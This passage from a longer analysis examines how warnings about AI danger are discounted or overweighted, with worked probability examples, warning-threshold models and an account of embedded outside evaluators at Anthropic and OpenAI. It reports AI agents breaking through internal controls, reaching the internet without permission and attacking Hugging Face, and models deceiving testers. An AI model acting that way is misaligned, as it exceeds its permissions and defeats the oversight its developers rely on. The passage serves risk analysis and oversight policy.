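Distrust can also spread from one person's false alarm to everyone who warns about the same subject. Some spread is reasonable, because warners may share a bad theory or copy one another, but a single false alarm should barely lower trust in the others. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that only 1 percent of warnings from AI warners as a group come true, and a 70 percent chance that 20 percent do. The listener should then give the next warning about a 14 percent chance of being true. If one person raises a false alarm, the figure for the next person falls only to 13 percent. After ten independent false alarms it would be 5 percent, so a long record of them can discredit a field.

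Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that single false alarms have a lasting effect. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they describe a "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the first person to raise an alarm about AI is always the most easily alarmed, and raises it too early. Others correctly dismiss it. When the technology later improves and the concern becomes serious, it is hard to raise again because society has learned to regard it as foolish.

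On this account, the bias arises when people judge new evidence by their memory of the old alarm, not when they dismiss the first alarm. The effect could also silence people who believe the evidence but expect to be ridiculed as Lemoine was. Fewer warnings would then reach the public, and outsiders might take the silence as a sign of safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is how AI companies handled claims of consciousness. Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat questions about its own consciousness as open, and OpenAI's rules of April 2025 barred ChatGPT from taking a definite position. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies suppressed the claims instead of investigating them. But a company that thought the question was open would also have good reason to stop its model from claiming to know the answer. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models that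 same month, less than three years after Lemoine's claim, so his early alarm had not kept every AI company from studying the subject.

The Lemoine effect describes some alarms about AI, but not all of them. Gary Marcus cited the GPT-2 alarm to argue against the one about Claude Mythos Preview, as the effect would predict, but more than 50 organisations still received early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. Many people dismissed early examples of deception as role-play, but deceptive behaviour in tests later led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

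The weaker claim that an early alarm makes later ones somewhat less persuasive could easily be true, but examples can't establish it. People remember the premature alarms that turned out to matter and forget both the premature ones that led nowhere and the concerns that nobody raised too early. A researcher could test the claim by reminding half of a group about Lemoine, then showing everyone the same new evidence about a different danger from AI. If the reminded half gave that evidence much less weight, they would be discounting it more than the calculation above can justify.

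### What survivors can observe

Nobody can look back on a correct warning of human extinction, so anyone who examines the record will find that all such warnings were wrong. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this kind of selection makes observers systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented those observers from existing.

They use the example of supervolcanoes. Suppose a planet has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives only 10 percent of eruptions. Of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 have no eruption, and life survives on 100 of the 1,000 that do. Observers therefore remain on 1,100 planets, of which only 100, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. Observers who took that frequency as the true probability would estimate it at 9 percent instead of 50, too low by a factor of 5.5. An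 earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), defines an "overconfidence parameter" for this bias and says the historical record is nearly useless when the parameter is much larger than 1.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The calculation derives what survivors will see from a known level of danger, whereas real observers know what they see and want to infer the danger. They should also count their own survival as evidence, because life is more likely to survive on a calm planet than on a dangerous one. Thomas argues that doing so cancels the bias exactly.

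If 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50 percent chance of an eruption and 1,000 calm planets each have a 10 percent chance, there will be 500 eruptions on the dangerous planets and 100 on the calm ones. A planet that has had an eruption is therefore five times as likely to be dangerous as calm. If life survives one eruption in ten, it survives 50 on the dangerous planets and 10 on the calm ones, which is still five to one. Survival depends on how many eruptions there were, so someone who already knows that number learns nothing more about their frequency from having survived them.

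Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's whole history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, whereas people on Earth could not. But both have the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player could learn nothing from surviving, they would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But a player who always swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while one who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance. One reader replied that people who can exist only as survivors should calculate differently, though he later withdrew his argument. According to the essay, the anthropic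 shadow does appear if there are many inhabited planets and observers should compare themselves only with others at the same point in their planet's history. Nobody has a good way to define "the same point" for alien life.

The choice of theory matters less in a simple case. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes a hypothetical cold war that had either a 99 or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. The two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence both imply that someone who finds that humanity survived should put the probability of the higher risk at 1.1 percent.

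Given these objections, survival is hard to dismiss as evidence. As with other failed warnings, it counts heavily against a confident forecast but only slightly against a forecast of 5 percent. Critics can also easily count the same survival more than once. Suppose ten people warn of the same 5 percent risk for the same year, and a listener thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or zero. If humanity survives the year, the listener should lower the probability that the risk was 5 percent from 50 to 49 percent. Treating the ten warnings as independent failures would wrongly lower it to 37 percent.

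### Too much alarm

People can also give warnings too much weight. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, 64 percent of the students who read the odds preferred a certain gain of 3 to an 80 percent chance of 4, although the gamble was worth 3.2 on average. They behaved as if the 20 percent chance of getting nothing were larger than it was. Someone who knows an AI danger only from written estimates might similarly overreact, while a colleague who has seen years of uneventful releases underreacts.

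Strong emotion can make people nearly indifferent to probability, which legal scholars call probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the risk was losing $20 instead, the answers were $1 and $18. A reader who is equally frightened by a 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction shows something similar, although with stakes that high either probability might justify the same action.

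Vivid incidents can lead people to avoid one danger by accepting a worse one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that this led to about 350 additional road deaths in the following three months. An AI company could make the same mistake if it assigned its best engineers to prevent a repeat of a famous break-in and left a worse but less memorable weakness open. Accounts of vivid incidents also rarely include the number of runs in which nothing happened.

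People searching for targets also raise many more false alarms when the targets are common, according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*. Staff who have just investigated a series of real breaches may therefore flag harmless behaviour for some time afterwards.

A different problem arises when no outcome could refute an alarm. Suppose somebody treats a model's deception as proof of misalignment and its honesty as proof that it is hiding something. The two results can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. Even if many dangerous models recognise tests and behave well, a pass should lower the estimated risk somewhat, unless dangerous models pass as often as safe ones. Sceptics make the same mistake when they dismiss every bad result as role-play and accept every good one as proof of safety.

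Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they discuss how the world will respond to warnings. They think a shocking event that makes people take AI seriously may never come, may come too late, or may provoke a confused response. Almost any outcome except a timely and sensible reaction would fit this forecast, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which reactions are sensible. They allow that the world might respond well, so the forecast could fail, but a sceptic would have trouble showing that it had.

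### Telling bias from sound discounting

We cannot tell from one unanswered warning whether the listener was biased or had good reason to doubt it, but we can tell by comparing responses to several warnings.

| What to vary | Sound discounting | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | Strong evidence gets a stronger response than weak evidence from the same source | The response is much the same for both |
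| The source's record | Trust recovers as the evidence improves, and falls if it gets worse | Trust stays where an early success or failure left it |
| The stakes | The listener acts on weaker evidence when a miss would do more damage | The listener requires the same evidence whatever the damage |

The Philadelphia nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, as we would expect if they were discounting alarms sensibly, based on both the evidence and the stakes. The comparison can still mislead, because a listener who believes a warning but would lose too much by acting on it will appear indifferent to the evidence. An investigator therefore also needs to ask what people believed and what they would have lost by responding.

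OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is mixed evidence of biased discounting. The company responded more strongly to the agents' takeover of its software store in July than to the network scan in June, as the evidence warranted. But when agents reached the internet without permission in May, it halted nothing, although such access is at least as worrying as a scan.

The July discovery should also have changed how OpenAI saw the earlier signs. It showed that agents would break through internal controls to reach their goals, which made the scan and the unauthorised internet access more likely to have been part of a dangerous pattern. Yet OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days later. This is the clearest sign of near-miss bias in the case, since finding and repairing the fault may have made the company feel safer. But the repairs did remove some of the danger, so resuming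 the tests doesn't by itself prove bias. OpenAI became far more cautious after the attack, but anyone would after a disaster, so this is weak evidence of how it responds to better evidence when nobody has yet been hurt.

The June decision looks weakest when the stakes are considered. Staff traced the scan to a hacking evaluation, which made it less suspicious because agents in such an evaluation scan networks as part of their work. But agents that are good at hacking can also do more damage if they escape. Suppose the explanation cut the alert's likelihood ratio from 20 to 2, while the agents' abilities raised the possible loss tenfold. That larger loss lowers the evidence required for a halt by about the same factor, so the case for stopping the run would have been as strong as for an unexplained scan by ordinary agents. OpenAI has published the staff's explanation of the scan, but not whether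 they considered what those agents could do if they escaped.

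## Setting warnings for people who learn to discount them

A threshold that is best for one decision can work badly over a long series of them. In the worked example, the developer minimised its losses by halting 7 dangerous models and 337 safe ones, assuming that every alarm leads to a halt. Managers who have sat through dozens of apparently pointless halts may start to overrule the safety team. The alarms then prevent less harm than calculated, and a different threshold may be better.

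### The boy and the villagers

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out the best warning threshold for an audience that dislikes false alarms. They begin with the villagers' costs in the fable. Answering a cry costs $60 if six people each lose an hour's work at $10, and a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above the break-even probability of 10 percent. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

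Suppose that only a share q of the villagers respond to a warning. If the probability of a wolf is p, the expected loss after a warning is

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L.

If q never changes, the best threshold is still C/L. But people may respond more often to a boy who warns only when he is fairly sure. Roulston and Smith model this as q = w^λ, where w is the lowest probability of a wolf at which he warns and λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect. Everyone always responds when λ is 0, but when λ is 1, a boy who warns whenever the probability is at least 10 percent gets a response from 10 percent of the villagers.

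To keep the algebra simple, they first assume that every probability between 0 and 1 comes up equally often, which means a wolf on half of all days. The average daily loss, as a share of L, is then

1/2 − w^λ × (1 − w) × ((1 + w)/2 − C/L).

The 1/2 is the loss without any warnings, and the rest is what the warnings save. A higher w makes more villagers respond but leaves fewer warnings for them to respond to. With the villagers' costs, the formula gives these results:

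| λ | Respond if he warns at 10% | Daily loss | Best threshold | Respond at that threshold | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $57 | 10% | 100% | $57 |
| 0.2 | 63% | $147 | 33% | 80% | $118 |
| 1 | 10% | $276 | 59% | 59% | $199 |
| 3 | 0.1% | $300 | 78% | 47% | $251 |

Without the boy, the loss would be $300 a day. When λ is 1, the best threshold rises from 10 to 59 percent, and the higher threshold cuts the loss by more than a quarter. Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that a public intolerant of false alarms might justify this threshold, which otherwise looks far too high for such destructive storms.

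The adjustment helps most when the cry-wolf effect is mild. For a hazard with a C/L of 1 percent, it can more than halve the expected loss when λ is about 0.2. With a much larger λ, people respond only to near-certain warnings, so the forecaster has to stay silent on many days when the hazard occurs. Nobody has measured λ for AI warnings, and Roulston and Smith chose their formula for convenience. In the larger of the tornado survey estimates, ten more percentage points of false alarms cut the response by about a tenth, which corresponds roughly to a λ of 0.1 to 0.3. The survey that found no effect is compatible with a λ of at most 0.1.

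The rarity of strong evidence matters even more. In a second version of the model, high probabilities are uncommon, as they are for extreme storms, and the best adjustment often saves less than 5 percent. The same is true for the developer in the worked example. If λ is 0.2, managers act on 40 percent of its alarms at the usual threshold of 1 percent. Raising the threshold to its best value, about 1.3 percent, reduces the total loss only from 1,842 to 1,839. Persuading managers to act on every alarm would reduce the loss to about 1,600.

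### What it costs to warn less

A developer worried about its credibility might still save its warnings for the worst cases by raising the threshold from 1 to 4 percent. It would then halt about 30 models in 10,000 instead of 344, but 93 percent of the halts would still be false alarms because dangerous models are so rare. It would also stop only 2 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 7. Even if managers obeyed every alarm, the total loss would be about 1,830, hardly better than with the frequent alarms they mostly ignored. Misses can also damage trust, as the surveys of missed tornadoes found.

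*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. In one study, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if their names would be public and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

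The team also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning the public and the government about two risks from AI. One was unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate, and the instructions described them as equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about criticism for raising the unlikely risk (an average rating of 3.56) than the likely one (2.96).

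These warnings were hypothetical, and the AI researchers rated how worried they were, not whether they would keep quiet. Even participants who would have had to warn about the virus under their own names leaned slightly towards warning. But the fear of blame has some basis, because in another of the studies, judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justified when the danger did not materialise, although the warner had known only the odds.

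If AI researchers do hold back warnings for this reason, they will hold back those about improbable disasters with a very large loss (L), which matter most in a cost-loss calculation. The public would hear only about the likelier disasters, so the public record would look better than the researchers' full set of concerns, and silence would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Anonymous reporting should help, though listeners can't check the track record of someone they can't identify. A trusted body could solve this by keeping each person's track record under a pseudonym.

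### Stating the probability

Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters state the probability and leave the decision to the listener. A forecaster who says only "yes" is guessing what listeners stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate, and no single guess can be right for everyone.

In the worked example, a listener whose break-even probability is 10 percent should act on only about 4 of the developer's 344 alarms. If all the alarms look alike, this listener can't tell which 4 and does best to ignore them all. Stating a probability with each alarm lets the listener act on those few and ignore the rest. It also makes less plausible an assumption behind the model of the villagers, that people who discount warnings ignore strong ones as often as weak ones.

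Experiments partly support this remedy. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting study, described earlier, including a probability increased compliance more than a small cut in false alarms did. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, review earlier work in which people made better decisions with numerical risks than with a single best guess, although they still fell short of the best results possible with the same information. Caviola and colleagues found that people judged a warner whose predicted danger never came to be more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said how likely the danger was.

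All of this works best when the probability is reliable. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. A safety team that gives a model a 3 percent chance of being dangerous relies on a disputed base rate and on error rates measured on other models, so the actual figure may be anywhere from 0.3 to 20 percent. The team can still state the likelihood ratio of its test result and let managers supply their own base rate. This at least shows whether they disagree about the evidence or about the base rate.

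### A second test before the halt

If a halt is disruptive and another test is easy to run, a developer can respond to the first alarm with another test. The first test can then have a lower threshold, because a false alarm leads only to an extra check.

If the developer in the worked example lowers the first threshold from 1.83 to 1.0, about 1,600 of the 10,000 models go to a second test. The table compares two versions of that test. One is as good as the first test, with a d′ of 1.5, and costs 4 percent as much as a halt. The other is a thorough audit with a d′ of 3.0 that costs 10 percent as much. The errors of both are independent of the first test's errors.

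| Policy | Dangerous models stopped (of 20) | Safe models halted | Total loss, including second tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 7 | 337 | 1,600 |
| Similar second test | 10 | 314 | 1,360 |
| Thorough audit | 13 | 96 | 990 |

Both policies reduce misses as well as false alarms. But even with the audit, about 88 percent of halts are false alarms, and the audit costs more than its price if it delays a launch. The gain is also smaller if both tests share a flaw, as several deception probes do. Manzey's experiments with plant operators are the best evidence that being able to check an alarm helps people keep responding to alarms, as long as they aren't too busy.

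A second test can also dismiss a true alarm. In the table, the similar test clears 3 or 4 of the 14 dangerous models that the first test flagged. OpenAI's staff may have dismissed a true alarm in June, when they checked the alert about the network scan and let the run continue.

### Smaller responses to weaker evidence

A developer can also respond to weak evidence with a measure short of a halt. Suppose a halt costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100, while restricting the model to a few trusted users costs 0.1 and prevents half the loss. The restriction then breaks even at a probability of 0.1/50, or 0.2 percent. Going from the restriction to a full halt costs another 0.9 and prevents another 50, so it is worthwhile only above 0.9/50, or 1.8 percent.

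With these rules and only the original test, the developer in the worked example fully halts about 135 models instead of 344, and the total loss falls from 1,600 to about 1,340. It also restricts around 2,140 models, more than a fifth of the total. If staff come to see restrictions as a formality and stop enforcing them, the developer will still have alarm fatigue, but over restrictions instead of halts.

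Some precautions don't depend on a warning, so nobody can later call them false alarms. Anthropic's training delay is one example. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and that it fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These measures reduce the harm from a dangerous model that the tests miss. But a company under commercial pressure can drop a precaution more easily when no specific finding supports it.

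### Keeping score

Grace's proposal to score people's predictions would protect honest warners from blame for a single miss, but the choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. The Brier score, a common choice, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. For events with a 2 percent chance, someone who always says 2 percent averages 0.0196 and someone who always says zero averages 0.0200, a difference too small to detect in almost any track record.

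A logarithmic score gives forecasters a larger penalty the less likely they said the actual outcome was. If an event happens 2 percent of the time, someone who says 2 percent gets an average penalty of 0.098, and someone who says 1 in 5,000 gets 0.17. Anyone who says zero gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. This rule penalises overconfident reassurance heavily, but only if some of the events happen.

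Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events are more practical to score. Before each release, a developer could record each staff member's estimate of the probability that the model will leave its test environment, misreport its actions to a customer or need an emergency restriction within three months. Over a few years, these records would show whose warnings about such failures deserve attention. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that they would be less useful for judging the same people's warnings of extinction.

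More simply, developers can explain each halt afterwards. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. She adds that repeated false alarms can make warnings less effective over time, but thinks explanations make people more willing to accept those too. Her note summarises research on natural hazards. An AI developer often can't say whether its alarm was false, but it can publish its test results, what it changed and what it still doesn't know.

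### Outside evaluators

Explanations and scores persuade only people who trust whoever supplies them. A company's warnings and reassurances are more credible when outsiders can inspect the evidence.

In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access matters because outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from that earlier stage, so testing the final version could not have prevented it.

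Anthropic was the first to do so, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team such access. The team's six members have company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs approval to publish.

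METR has since published several reviews of Anthropic, all from work that began before these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the one closest to the subject of misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and had the least access, working solely from the company's internal report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

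A larger investigation examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The 11-week study found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Readers of the public version therefore have to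 trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

METR's record gives listeners some reason to trust its endorsements, because it has criticized Anthropic before. In May 2026 it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A listener who had discounted the company's reassurance as self-interested should give more weight to the part that METR confirmed, and should pay more attention to the threshold.

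OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

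These terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo's team can't have a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance unless the company is told. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

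According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect the final report from some kinds of selective publication, but they do less to ensure that the evaluators hear about a problem.

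An incident in October may discourage employees from sharing warnings. OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Employees who fear for their jobs have a much stronger reason to keep a doubtful warning to themselves than the participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies had.

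The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter by a group of evaluators who argued that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with. An evaluator that fears losing a client may raise its threshold for reporting a problem, just as a developer that fears losing sales may raise its threshold for a halt.

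On November 30 Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his plan would also require independent safety tests and let the government block models it judged unsafe. Under the voluntary agreements, an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn the developer and, within limits, the public, but the developer still decides whether to halt.
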